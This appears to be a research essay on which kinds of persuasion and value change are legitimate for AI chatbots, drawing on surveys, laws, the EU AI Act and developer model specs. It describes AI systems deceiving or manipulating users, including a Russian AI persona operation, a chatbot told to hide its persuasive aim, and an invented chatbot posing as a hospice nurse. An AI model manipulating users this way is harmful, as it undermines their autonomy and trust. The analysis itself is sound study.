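Advertising has also entered chatbots. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from answers, and never let them influence what ChatGPT said. It also promised not to share conversations with advertisers or show ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Meta had begun in December 2025 to use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their ads on Facebook and Instagram, though it said it would exclude topics such as religion, health and political views. Anthropic said its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads.

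OpenAI's limits address an older worry about paid advice. Readers can discount a labelled ad beneath an answer, much as they can an ad beside a newspaper article. But if an advertiser paid to change the answer itself, the influence would be hidden and would come from a source the user trusts. Users can't check that this never happens, so the distinction depends on the company keeping its word.

States have used AI to hide who is speaking. In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian operation. An editor at the state broadcaster RT had organised the development of the operation's software, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later led the Kremlin-funded organisation that used it. The software used AI to create fictitious people, many supposedly American, who promoted the Russian government's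 positions. The Zurich researchers' accounts relied on a similar deception, although the researchers were not working for a state.

Propaganda can also reach people through chatbots that aren't designed to spread it. Forum AI had experts judge more than 12,500 chatbot responses and found that about 15% cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, rising to 35% for questions on foreign policy. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an article in the newsletter anchorchange, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, suggests one reason is that many news organisations block AI companies from their sites, while state media leave theirs open. An answer may cite Chinese state media to report what China's government thinks, without endorsing it, but a user who sees only the answer may not realise where its claims came from.

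### Surveys on AI that argues, advises or tailors messages

The Reddit case couldn't show whether people object to AI when its use is disclosed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this with 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue they cared about and read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The description stated whether they would talk to a human or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. The table shows how each feature changed average ratings on a seven-point scale.

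| Change in the description | Acceptability, US | Acceptability, UK | Threat to freedom, US | Threat to freedom, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot instead of human | −0.58 | −0.55 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Persuasion instead of information | −0.50 | −0.57 | +0.87 | +0.79 |

People objected to the chatbot even when it was used openly. They found it less acceptable whether it was meant to persuade or only to inform, although it didn't make them less willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people feel that persuasion threatens their freedom to keep their opinions, and that a machine seems to them the wrong kind of participant in politics.

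The penalty for persuasion also applied to human campaigners who were open about their aim, which makes it harder to claim that people accept change through argument. Perhaps people accept that an argument may change their minds but don't welcome a stranger who sets out to do it. The study's design probably made the reaction stronger, since the campaign always opposed the participant on an issue they cared about. Participants also didn't have an actual conversation, and they might have thought better of a chatbot that turned out to be polite and well informed.

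In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 73.7% said campaigns should always have to disclose the use of AI in their messages, according to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026). But 44.7% also said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign had used AI to write its materials. Many people therefore want campaigns to disclose something that would make them think less of the campaign. The second figure may overstate the effect on their actual support, since deceptive uses of AI had little effect on party ratings in 2024.

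Seeking advice from a chatbot is different because the voter starts the conversation. Even so, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans said in March 2026 that they wouldn't be comfortable using one to help choose a candidate. Comfort varied more by age than by party, with 48% of people aged 30 to 49 comfortable with the idea, compared with 22% of those aged 65 or over. The survey didn't ask whether people are free to use a chatbot this way, and someone who would never do so might still think that others are.

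Fewer people objected to more limited uses. In the same survey, 24% said they used chatbots to check political claims, and 23% said they used them to learn about a current issue. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of American adults used chatbots to get news.

Tailored messages remain unpopular. In a 2026 poll by the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, 43% of voters accepted campaigns using AI to analyse voter data, but only 26% accepted personalised messages. As anchorchange points out, campaigns analyse the data largely to personalise the messages. People may not know this, or they may mind the message more than the analysis because the message is meant to change them.

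### Norms that may have moved since 2022

All these reactions came after ChatGPT's release, so they are only indirect evidence of what the public thought in November 2022. Some probably reflect older norms, since many people objected to manipulative or personalised political ads before then. A person wouldn't need to know about chatbots to understand the complaints about invented identities on Reddit and fabricated scenes in campaign ads.

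It is harder to tell when people began to object to AI itself. In April 2024, Jungherr and colleagues asked 1,199 Americans about 15 uses of AI in campaigns. For each deceptive use, between 64% and 70% said it violated a norm, but 53% said the same about using AI for transcription, which influences no one. Much of the disapproval may therefore reflect a general dislike of AI, which could have grown since 2022 for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as worry about jobs. In the Rainey Center's poll, 60% of voters thought AI would destroy jobs.

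Opinion could also have moved the other way, as people got used to asking chatbots for help and advice. The younger adults who are comfortable with chatbots' advice on voting may be early examples. Nobody can tell how much of either change has happened without answers to the same questions from before November 2022. Later surveys may also be less reliable if AI bots are answering them in place of real people. In a March 2026 Verasight survey, 80% of Americans said they were concerned that this was happening.

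## Laws and published rules on influencing people

British law and public opinion have differed on which ways of influencing people are acceptable. About half of the Britons whom Reisch and Sunstein surveyed in 2015 approved of subliminal health messages in cinemas, although British law had long banned subliminal techniques on television and radio. Many Britons also objected to political targeting, which parties could do legally.

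A law is evidence of what legislators were willing to have courts and regulators enforce. That may be less than the public would like, because some bad conduct is impossible to police or because an industry has lobbied against a ban. Mike broke no law when he made his daughter feel too guilty to visit New York, but few people would think that makes what he did acceptable. A ban is usually better evidence of public attitudes than the absence of one, especially if it has survived several changes of government.

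### Five kinds of influence in 2022

The table summarises the rules in force when ChatGPT appeared. The European Union leaves many of these matters to its member states.

| Influence | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advertising | No specific statute, but the broadcasting regulator opposes it | Illegal on television and radio | Illegal on television and on-demand video |
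| False commercial claims | Illegal | Illegal, and against an industry code | Illegal |
| False political claims | Mostly legal, apart from defamation | Mostly legal, except about a candidate's character or conduct | No common rule |
| Government propaganda at home | No federal money for covert or purely partisan messages | Conventions for ministers and officials, and a statute for local councils | No common rule |
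| Undue influence over wills and contracts | Courts can cancel the result | Courts can cancel the result | National law, plus common rules on pressure in consumer sales |

The British rule on subliminal messages covers any technique that influences people "without their being aware, or fully aware" of it. It applies whatever the message is, even if it promotes a good cause. American regulators were less strict in practice. In 2000, a Republican television ad attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan showed the word "RATS" for a thirtieth of a second. The Federal Communications Commission, which had declared subliminal techniques contrary to the public interest in 1974, questioned the stations and closed the case without a penalty.

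All three jurisdictions banned false commercial claims. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices also covered harassment and undue pressure, but it expressly allowed ordinary exaggeration that nobody takes literally. None of these laws required an advertisement to offer reasons. A perfume company could associate its product with romance as long as it didn't lie about the perfume's contents. Such advertising was legal, though it would count as manipulation under many philosophical definitions.

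Limits on government propaganda mostly concerned secrecy and party advantage. Since the early 1950s, the US Congress has regularly forbidden federal agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2005, its auditors found that the Department of Education had broken this rule by paying the commentator Armstrong Williams to promote an education law without disclosing the payment to his audience. The department could have bought an advertisement in its own name. In Britain, a 1986 statute stops local councils from publishing material that seems designed to win support for a party. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1977 that a government may inform the public but may not use public money to campaign for its own re-election.

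Governments treated foreign propaganda more harshly. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting to its members. Health ministries could lawfully campaign against smoking everywhere, so propaganda in the broad sense that includes open government persuasion was not illegal in itself.

Courts came closest to a general theory of manipulation in cases about wills and contracts. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), an English judge held that relatives may appeal to a dying person's affection, gratitude or pity, but that pressure invalidates a will if it can "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment". English courts are stricter about contracts and gifts made during a person's lifetime. If one person trusted and depended on another, and the transaction is hard to explain in any ordinary way, the stronger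 party has to show that the weaker one acted freely, usually with evidence of independent advice.

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) applied this to something much like Elsa's cult. Mary Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given it her property. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The judges thought she could have recovered what remained of the gift if she hadn't waited about six years after leaving to ask for it. But they considered only the property. Nobody asked them whether she had acquired her faith legitimately, and the law gave them no way to undo a belief.

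The other rules likewise protected purchases, bequests, public money and sometimes votes, all of which a court can identify and often reverse. As of 2022, lawmakers had written many rules about obtaining a person's signature but very few about changing what that person cares about.

### Why politicians could say what advertisers could not

In 2022, the British advertising industry's code required ads to be "legal, decent, honest and truthful" but excluded political ads, both online and offline. It had covered some political ads until 1999. The industry ended that coverage partly because rulings on complaints would usually have come after the vote, and partly because the parties couldn't agree on rules of their own.

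The main argument for this freedom is that nobody can be trusted to judge which political claims are false. Governments have an interest in how voters judge claims about them, and elections are often partly about whether such claims are true. In 2010, an anti-abortion group planned billboards accusing an Ohio congressman, Steve Driehaus, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion because he had supported Barack Obama's healthcare law. Driehaus said this was false and complained to a state commission under an Ohio law against election lies. The billboard owner refused to run the ads. People still disagree about whether the accusation was fair, but the complaint helped keep it off the billboards in the last weeks of the campaign. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2016.

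Defenders of this freedom also expect a candidate's opponent to answer lies, since the opponent has every reason to expose false claims, whereas a toothpaste buyer may never hear from an independent dentist.

The objection is that voters who believed a lie may have to live with the winner for years, whereas a customer who bought a useless product can return it. The reply may also reach fewer people than the lie, especially if one side has more money. And courts can sometimes decide these cases without obvious harm to democracy. In 2010, British judges removed Phil Woolas from Parliament for making false statements about his opponent's character, in a seat he had won by 103 votes. But the law they used covers only false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, so a lie about a party's plans for hospitals would have been legal.

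Britain dealt with unequal political spending in another way, by banning paid political ads on television and radio. An animal rights group challenged the ban, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld it by nine votes to eight, accepting that wealthy groups might otherwise distort public debate. The US Supreme Court had rejected that kind of reasoning in 1976, when it held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. Both courts were defending democratic debate, but they disagreed about whether it needs protection from wealthy groups or from the government.

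Zhu and colleagues see a case for extending the British code to political ads, although supporters of different parties would often disagree about which ads broke it. The paper also cites research by Baum and others that found people's support for regulating targeted political ads depended partly on whether they expected their own party to benefit. Codes of conduct, which the Netherlands and Germany have tried, avoid putting the state in charge of regulating political ads, but parties can ignore them more easily.

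The legality of political lies is poor evidence that people accepted lying as a way to change values. Legislators and judges permitted political falsehoods mainly because they distrusted whoever would have to police them. It would therefore be a mistake for a snapshot of the period's norms to list political deception as acceptable because it was legal.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a more general rule against manipulation than any of these older laws. The rule is in Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only when several conditions are all met.

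Two invented cases show what the elements cover. In one, an app imitates the voice of a pensioner's son and persuades the pensioner to send his savings to a stranger. In the other, a chatbot pretends to be a hospice nurse, talks with Miriam every evening for a month about made-up patients, and turns her firmly against assisted dying.

The law applies only if someone has put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it, so both the developer and the business that deploys the system can be responsible. A human con artist using the same script would fall under other laws.

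The system must use subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published in February 2025, give examples such as images that appear too briefly to notice, background sounds that make a user anxious, and a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative. The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly, so a system could qualify even if nobody planned the manipulation. It might have learned manipulative methods from its training data, or because they earned it good ratings during training. This is close to Klenk's view that manipulation requires carelessness rather than intent. The Act's preamble adds that a technique can count even if people know about it, if they still can't resist it. Both the false son and the false nurse would probably meet this requirement.

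The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the person must take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Legislators borrowed most of this wording from the 2005 directive on commercial practices, which defined how a trader might distort a consumer's choice. The pensioner's transfer is plainly such a decision. Miriam has changed her mind but may not have decided anything. Unless she then votes, signs a petition or refuses to help a dying relative, it is hard to identify any behaviour that the chatbot distorted.

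Finally, the decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The preamble refers mainly to important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and says that harm may accumulate over time. Losing one's savings counts, but being led by a month of lies to vote against assisted dying probably doesn't, because courts have no accepted way to treat a sincere vote as an injury to the voter. The ban therefore seems not to cover the case that looks most like illegitimate value change.

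A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It has similar requirements for distorted behaviour and significant harm. In 2023, the European Parliament wanted to add known or predicted personality traits, but the final law left them out.

The Commission distinguishes this from lawful persuasion, in which a system is open about what it is doing and respects people's ability to choose. The preamble also protects ordinary advertising that complies with other laws. Like the commercial rules of 2022, the Act allows advertising in general but prohibits particular methods.

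#### Behaviour but not preferences

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised this focus on behaviour while the law was still a draft. They argued that a system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later, when nobody would connect the two. They proposed explicitly banning AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate people's preferences.

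They also wanted clearer definitions. In their view, people make an informed decision only if they understand the choice, have accurate information, aren't being manipulated and know how the AI is influencing them. They wanted to extend the protection of personality traits to other psychological traits, such as how suggestible or easily hypnotised someone is. The final text still refers only to behaviour.

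The legislators had a reasonable case for regulating distorted behaviour rather than distorted preferences. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a liking or disliking. Every song recommendation affects preferences in this sense, and a regulator who had to separate distorted likings from healthy ones would have to settle the question on which Noggle, Klenk and Ammann disagree. Behaviour at least leaves a record, and the Act's reference to accumulated harm partly covers slow effects.

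The proposal might not help Miriam much either, because the requirement of harm matters at least as much as the word "behaviour". Even if Article 5 covered preferences, she would still have to show significant harm, and the obvious harm in her case is that someone changed her values by deceiving her. Unless the law counted that as a harm in itself, Article 5 still wouldn't prohibit the false nurse.

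#### Voting and political advertising

The AI Act classifies systems designed to influence how people vote as high-risk, so they are allowed but must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. Zhu and colleagues note that a separate EU regulation requires political ads to have clear labels and information about sponsors and targeting techniques. Most of that regulation has applied since October 2025. To target political ads online, advertisers may use only personal data that people have provided for that purpose with explicit consent, and they may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions or religion. The regulation doesn't require the ads to be true. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply.

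### What developers tell their models

AI companies also publish their own rules, which cover moral and political conversation in far more detail than any law. These rules are weaker evidence of public norms than laws are, because unelected people wrote them, all after ChatGPT's release. But they show how companies have tried to turn ideas about legitimate influence into instructions.

#### OpenAI

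OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which Mowshowitz discussed at the time in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Taken literally, that rule would have prevented a chatbot from giving Miriam the good argument she wanted to hear. Later versions replaced it with a ban on the model having its own agenda.

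The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) explicitly prohibits the model from steering users through psychological manipulation, concealed facts or selective emphasis, but it permits most persuasion on request. A user who writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind should therefore get a real argument. The ten true stories about assisted dying would break the rule if the model chose them to sway Miriam, but not if she had asked for the strongest case against her view.

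Under that version, a model asked a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and perspectives without taking a side, but it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI admits that neutrality may be controversial and explains that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Whether the model stays neutral depends on how much people agree about the question, so a model following the same rule in 1800 might have stayed neutral on slavery.

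The 2025 text was strictest about content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. Neither users nor developers could override the rule against it. The model would write a speech for a candidate but not a letter that played on a neighbour's insecurities. If a 41-year-old father of two asked it to challenge his choice of candidate, it would give him general arguments and neutral information relevant to his interests, but it wouldn't fully tailor its arguments to him. Otherwise, anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

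The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five underlying values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the company's red lines unchanged, including its commitment not to allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Objectivity also remains a firm default. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks a person wants to hear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had explained in March that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change of stance visible.

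Mowshowitz quotes a new passage about the gap between what people want now and what they might want on reflection. Under it, the model may point out consequences that users have overlooked and help them reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually think as a decision they have already made. An AI that predicted Miriam would change her mind would therefore have to wait until she did.

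The weakest point is that someone other than the reader can choose the viewpoint. The 2025 text allowed a developer to build a chatbot that argued against affirmative action, and acknowledged that users might not know about the instruction. OpenAI promises not to compromise objectivity in this way in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But another company could build a slanted writing assistant on OpenAI's models and expose its users to the hidden influence that Jakesch and colleagues studied, unless some other policy prohibited it.

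#### Anthropic

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that the company published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, moving away from a simple list of rules. *Claude's Constitution* gives priority to good values and judgement over strict rules, except where mistakes would have severe consequences, judgement may be unreliable, or the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

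The constitution's rules on influence closely resemble the philosophical definitions. Claude may offer evidence and arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. The constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test would rule out the false nurse without proof of harm.

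The constitution compares Claude's political role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude gives balanced information on contested questions and doesn't volunteer opinions on them. If Miriam asked for its view of assisted dying, Claude could decline to share it while admitting that it had one. This reticence applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and it doesn't justify false balance where the evidence is clear. Claude can still write a one-sided essay on request, since Claude and the person asking both understand that the essay doesn't state Claude's own views.

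These principles govern Claude's own honesty. Whether Claude should help a campaign persuade other people is a question about harm, which the constitution largely leaves to Claude's judgement, though a separate usage policy restricts deceptive election content and voter targeting. OpenAI's fixed rule is easier to predict and test. But it treats an honest leaflet for pensioners about pension policy with some of the suspicion due to a letter exploiting a neighbour's fears, and a model using judgement could distinguish the two. Such a model is also easier to manipulate, however. The fake father of two illustrates this problem, which Anthropic itself gives as a reason for firm rules.

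The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises another difficulty. Under the constitution, Claude should support an environment in which people can trust what they learn from AI, but should also show some loyalty to Anthropic. It isn't clear how Claude should treat a researcher investigating the company or a user comparing it with a competitor, since a hidden preference for Anthropic in those cases would resemble advertising.

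#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has treated harmful manipulation mainly as a dangerous capability to be measured. In September 2025 it added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Before releasing such a model, the company has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

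This threshold is of little use for judging an ordinary conversation, because a chatbot that misled only Miriam would fall far below it and an honest one could have the capability to cross it. For everyday use, Google's guidance for its Gemini app favours balanced answers on contested topics unless the user requests a particular perspective, and its usage policy forbids deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes. In April 2025 OpenAI, unlike Google, removed persuasion from the capability risks it tracks under its own framework and left it to the Model Spec, its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

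Measuring capability can reveal a risk that regulating individual messages can miss. A model could follow every rule about honesty and balance and still shift millions of people's opinions slightly in the same direction, which no reviewer would notice by reading single conversations.

#### Whether models follow the rules

Published rules describe how developers intend their models to behave, which can differ from how the models do behave. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers and found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's Spec 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions. Those models are now old, but according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said in October 2026 that its current models didn't fully reflect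 the new Spec either.

The rules also change quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October revision was a fifth. Parliament would need years to change the law on undue influence that many times.

### Where the rules are stricter for AI than for people

In 2022, a political consultant in any of the three jurisdictions could write a letter aimed at the fears of one age group, and a newspaper columnist could spend a career trying to change readers' morals. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, its chatbot had to refuse to write such a letter, and all three companies discourage their chatbots from trying to change users' morals unless asked. The AI Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines when this isn't obvious, whereas people can usually argue online under a false name.

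In some respects, the rules for AI are no stricter than the older ones. Consumer law forbids a misleading advertisement even if it costs the buyer only a few pence, while Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Chatbots may write one-sided political speeches for people who ask for them, much as human speechwriters do.

The extra strictness is partly because the case for free political persuasion fits AI badly. That case depends on rivals who can hear a claim and answer it. A chatbot talks to each user in private, and a popular one could give the same slant to hundreds of millions of people before anybody noticed. Fear of the state refereeing speech is also less relevant when a company restricts its own product, since citizens can still say whatever the chatbot won't. But some of that fear remains, because the company becomes a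 referee instead. OpenAI acknowledges something like this when it says that training models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Some of the neutrality may also reflect self-interest rather than any view about how values should change. One of the goals in the 2025 Spec was to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, and a company with customers in every party has good commercial reasons to avoid taking sides.

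These rules most resemble the older law of undue influence. People ask chatbots about their medical results, debts and quarrels, as they might ask a doctor or a solicitor, and often can't check the answers. English courts have long demanded more of such advisers than of a stranger making a speech. A client can ask a court to cancel a gift that her solicitor talked her into, but in most cases a user whose chatbot has talked her into a new conviction has only the company's published promise that it wouldn't try to.

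## What the pre-AI norms permit an aligned system to do

An AI that acts on the values the public held in November 2022 would need to know when it may change those values. Nobody asked the public this question, so the answer has to come from what acceptable influences had in common. Four features recur in the surveys, experiments and laws: the speaker gives reasons, the influence is visible, the audience knows who is speaking and what they stand to gain, and the listener can answer, refuse and hear rival speakers. Some have much better support than others.

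### Four features of acceptable influence

The evidence most directly supports permitting an aligned system to give reasons. People objected much less to an imagined adviser's influence on their vote when he gave reasons, and most Americans leaned towards openness to evidence. People may have accepted other kinds of influence too, since personal stories also change minds and few people seem to object to them.

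Visible influence has almost as much support. Reisch and Sunstein found that people preferred open health messages to subliminal ones, and British and European law banned subliminal broadcasts. But many people also accepted the subliminal messages, so the public did not always insist on visible influence.

There is less evidence that people wanted to know the speaker's interest. British viewers who accepted a political ad often said it was clear who had placed it and who had paid for it. In a much later and more direct test, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that promoted a policy on a campaign's behalf. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and to hide that aim. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label about AI, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's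 instructions.

The chatbot moved people 12.6 points towards the policy without a notice, 13.1 points with the label and 6.3 points when they had seen the instructions. The label probably made little difference because at least 98% of every group knew they had talked with an AI. Those who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and thought the campaign's methods less acceptable. They may have been reacting to the order to hide the aim rather than to the aim, since the notice disclosed both. The experiment took place in July 2026, so it shows that this information matters to people now but doesn't establish that they considered it essential in 2022.

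The evidence that people want to hear rival views comes mainly from surveys about news. Pew Research Center's *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of ‘bothsidesism’* reports that 76% of American adults surveyed thought journalists should always strive to give all sides equal coverage. The survey had 9,388 respondents in February 2022, according to the Institute for Public Relations. The journalists' association AEJ (2021) quotes figures showing that 74% of people across 46 countries preferred news that gives a range of views and lets them decide. People may not expect the same balance from a columnist or a friend.

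The requirement that the listener be able to answer and refuse is mostly an inference from institutions. English courts ask whether the weaker party to a gift had independent advice, and voters can reverse an election result at the next election. But no survey asked people whether they would accept a change of mind caused by someone they couldn't answer.

An AI can have all four features if it gives honest reasons, makes its aim plain, discloses who controls it, and leaves users free to object, stop and look elsewhere. Some researchers already write similar rules for AI. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a set of values that permits influencing people only through legitimate means such as evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and rules out exploiting their biases or nudging them towards conclusions without telling them. However, nearly every speaker who argued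 with people before ChatGPT was human, so there are two ways to apply the older norms to an AI.

### Whether the source matters as well as the process

On a process-only reading, a sound argument from an AI counts as argument, because its soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. If a chatbot gives Miriam good evidence about how often palliative care fails to relieve pain, she has the same reason to reconsider as if a doctor had shown it to her. Refusing to count her change of mind as legitimate would also go against her wish to hear good arguments.

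Listeners rarely see the whole process. They can examine the reasons a chatbot gives them, but not the ones it left out or the instructions it received. A chatbot can also make far more claims in one conversation than they could check. Human speakers select their evidence too, but opponents and editors are usually there to correct them. An account of the process that covers only one conversation leaves out this correction, which was much of what made argument trustworthy.

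On one reading, the older norms also depend on who is speaking, because people formed them when there were many accountable speakers, most with limited reach. There is good evidence that people cared about the source of influence. They objected less to influence from someone who shared their outlook, even when an app delivered it, and courts have long held solicitors to a higher standard than strangers.

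*AI and My Values* (2026), a study of users' views on how well chatbots understand their values, gives one reason to treat AI differently. It argues that people have evolved to detect and evaluate ordinary human motives such as status, affection and resources, whereas an AI "risks nothing in the exchange". In the study, 65% of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, but only 35% believed it can have them. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adds that an AI may influence someone without an identifiable human intention behind it. In that case, the listener may have no one's motives to judge.

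Arguing back also achieves less with a chatbot than with a politician, who may have to stop using an argument after losing it in public. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people who debated with a language model sometimes changed its stance, for example through personal stories or emotional appeals. But the change usually affects only that conversation, and the chatbot can repeat the same argument to its next user.

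The source-sensitive reading risks ruling out too much. Books and television reached millions of people long before 2022, and most people would consider reading Plato a good way to change one's mind, even though nobody can hold him to account. If the real problems are a lack of accountability and too much reach, then legal liability, outside audits and competition between AI systems might solve them without a ban on AI arguments.

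The proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* could make this reading more precise. AI systems would follow standards suited to their social roles, and the people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards. A debating tutor could then argue hard for one side, while a general assistant might have to be as reticent as a good doctor.

The source-sensitive reading fits the older evidence better, since people clearly judged speakers as well as arguments. They might still have accepted some AI speakers, because their trust in a source could extend to its app.

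### A user undecided about assisted dying

Suppose Anna uses a popular chatbot and doesn't know whether the law should allow assisted dying. She is probably easier to influence than someone with a settled view. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) found that arguments from online discussions about subjects such as abortion and the death penalty changed the opinions of people who started out neutral more than those of other people.

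The table gives a verdict on six things the chatbot might do. "Open" means that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| What the chatbot does | If only the process matters | If the source matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both sides when asked | Permitted | Permitted |
| States a view when asked | Permitted if it gives reasons | Open |
| Argues for a view unasked | Permitted only if it announces its aim | Probably not permitted |
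| Fits arguments to her personality | Not permitted in secret; open if she agrees | Not permitted in secret; open if she agrees |
| Leaves out the strongest counterargument | Not permitted unless she asked for one side | Not permitted unless she asked for one side |
| Gives millions of users the same case | Permitted | Open |

#### Giving both sides when asked

This is the easiest case, because Anna asked for the information and large majorities wanted the same from journalists. The main objection is that balance can mislead. The Reuters Institute's *Impartiality is still key for news audiences* describes critics who think balance has given extreme views undue prominence and helped to legitimise climate change denial. The chatbot should therefore present the moral disagreement about assisted dying fairly without treating factual errors as one side.

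A balanced list of arguments can still push Anna if the chatbot always weighs them in the same way. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. After 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two, their moral inclinations moved towards that chatbot's. Two weeks later they were still closer to it than at the start, although the effect of the rule-based chatbot had partly faded.

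In a second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed with them. The chatbot that reasoned from rules strengthened people's rule-based moral inclinations, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that this lowered agreement with legalising assisted dying by 0.22 points. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.01 to 0.49. It covers only the effect that the statistical model attributes to the change in moral inclinations, so it doesn't show that overall support fell. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy.

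A fair answer to Anna would therefore include both the arguments and different ways of weighing them. Even then, it might have some influence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. People who always receive balanced answers may become less willing to take a side. This effect is worth watching for, but it hardly justifies denying Anna an answer she asked for.

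#### Stating a view when asked

If Anna asks what the chatbot thinks, she knows its answer may influence her and can decide what to make of it. On the process-only reading, the chatbot may answer if it explains its reasons and includes the best reply to them. A bare verdict is riskier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how chatbots can disempower their users, counts it as a distortion of a user's values when the user adopts a chatbot's confident moral judgement without thinking critically about it.

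The source-sensitive reading leaves the matter open. A friend's view of assisted dying may draw on a parent's death and on years of acting on the same principles, whereas a chatbot's view depends on its training, which Anna knows little about. But people have always let trusted advisers influence them, and Anna may trust the chatbot. Leading developers tell their models to hold back on such questions by default, but they wrote those rules after 2022, so the rules are weak evidence of the older norms.

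#### Raising the subject unasked

Suppose Anna wants help choosing a care home for her mother, and the chatbot starts making the case for assisted dying. Part of the objection is that she has every reason to think it is still helping her with care homes. Canvassers also turn up uninvited, but their purpose is usually obvious within a few seconds. The chatbot would have to announce its aim before it began arguing, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that telling her she is talking to an AI would not be enough.

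On the source-sensitive reading, the chatbot would be more like a solicitor who uses a meeting about a house sale to lobby a client about euthanasia. Anna came for help with something else and may depend on the answer. The verdict is only "probably not permitted" because the law of undue influence concerns gifts and contracts, and extending it to opinions is an inference. If Anna asks which legal options a dying patient has, the case is different because assisted dying may be part of the answer.

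#### Fitting arguments to personality

The 2017 study of online arguments found that conscientious people responded more to emotional arguments and agreeable people more to factual ones. Suppose the chatbot infers that Anna is conscientious and gives her a harrowing story instead of a better argument. This is manipulation on Klenk's definition, because the chatbot chose the story for its likely effect on her, not for whether the story gives her a good reason. Personalised political advertising was also unpopular before ChatGPT.

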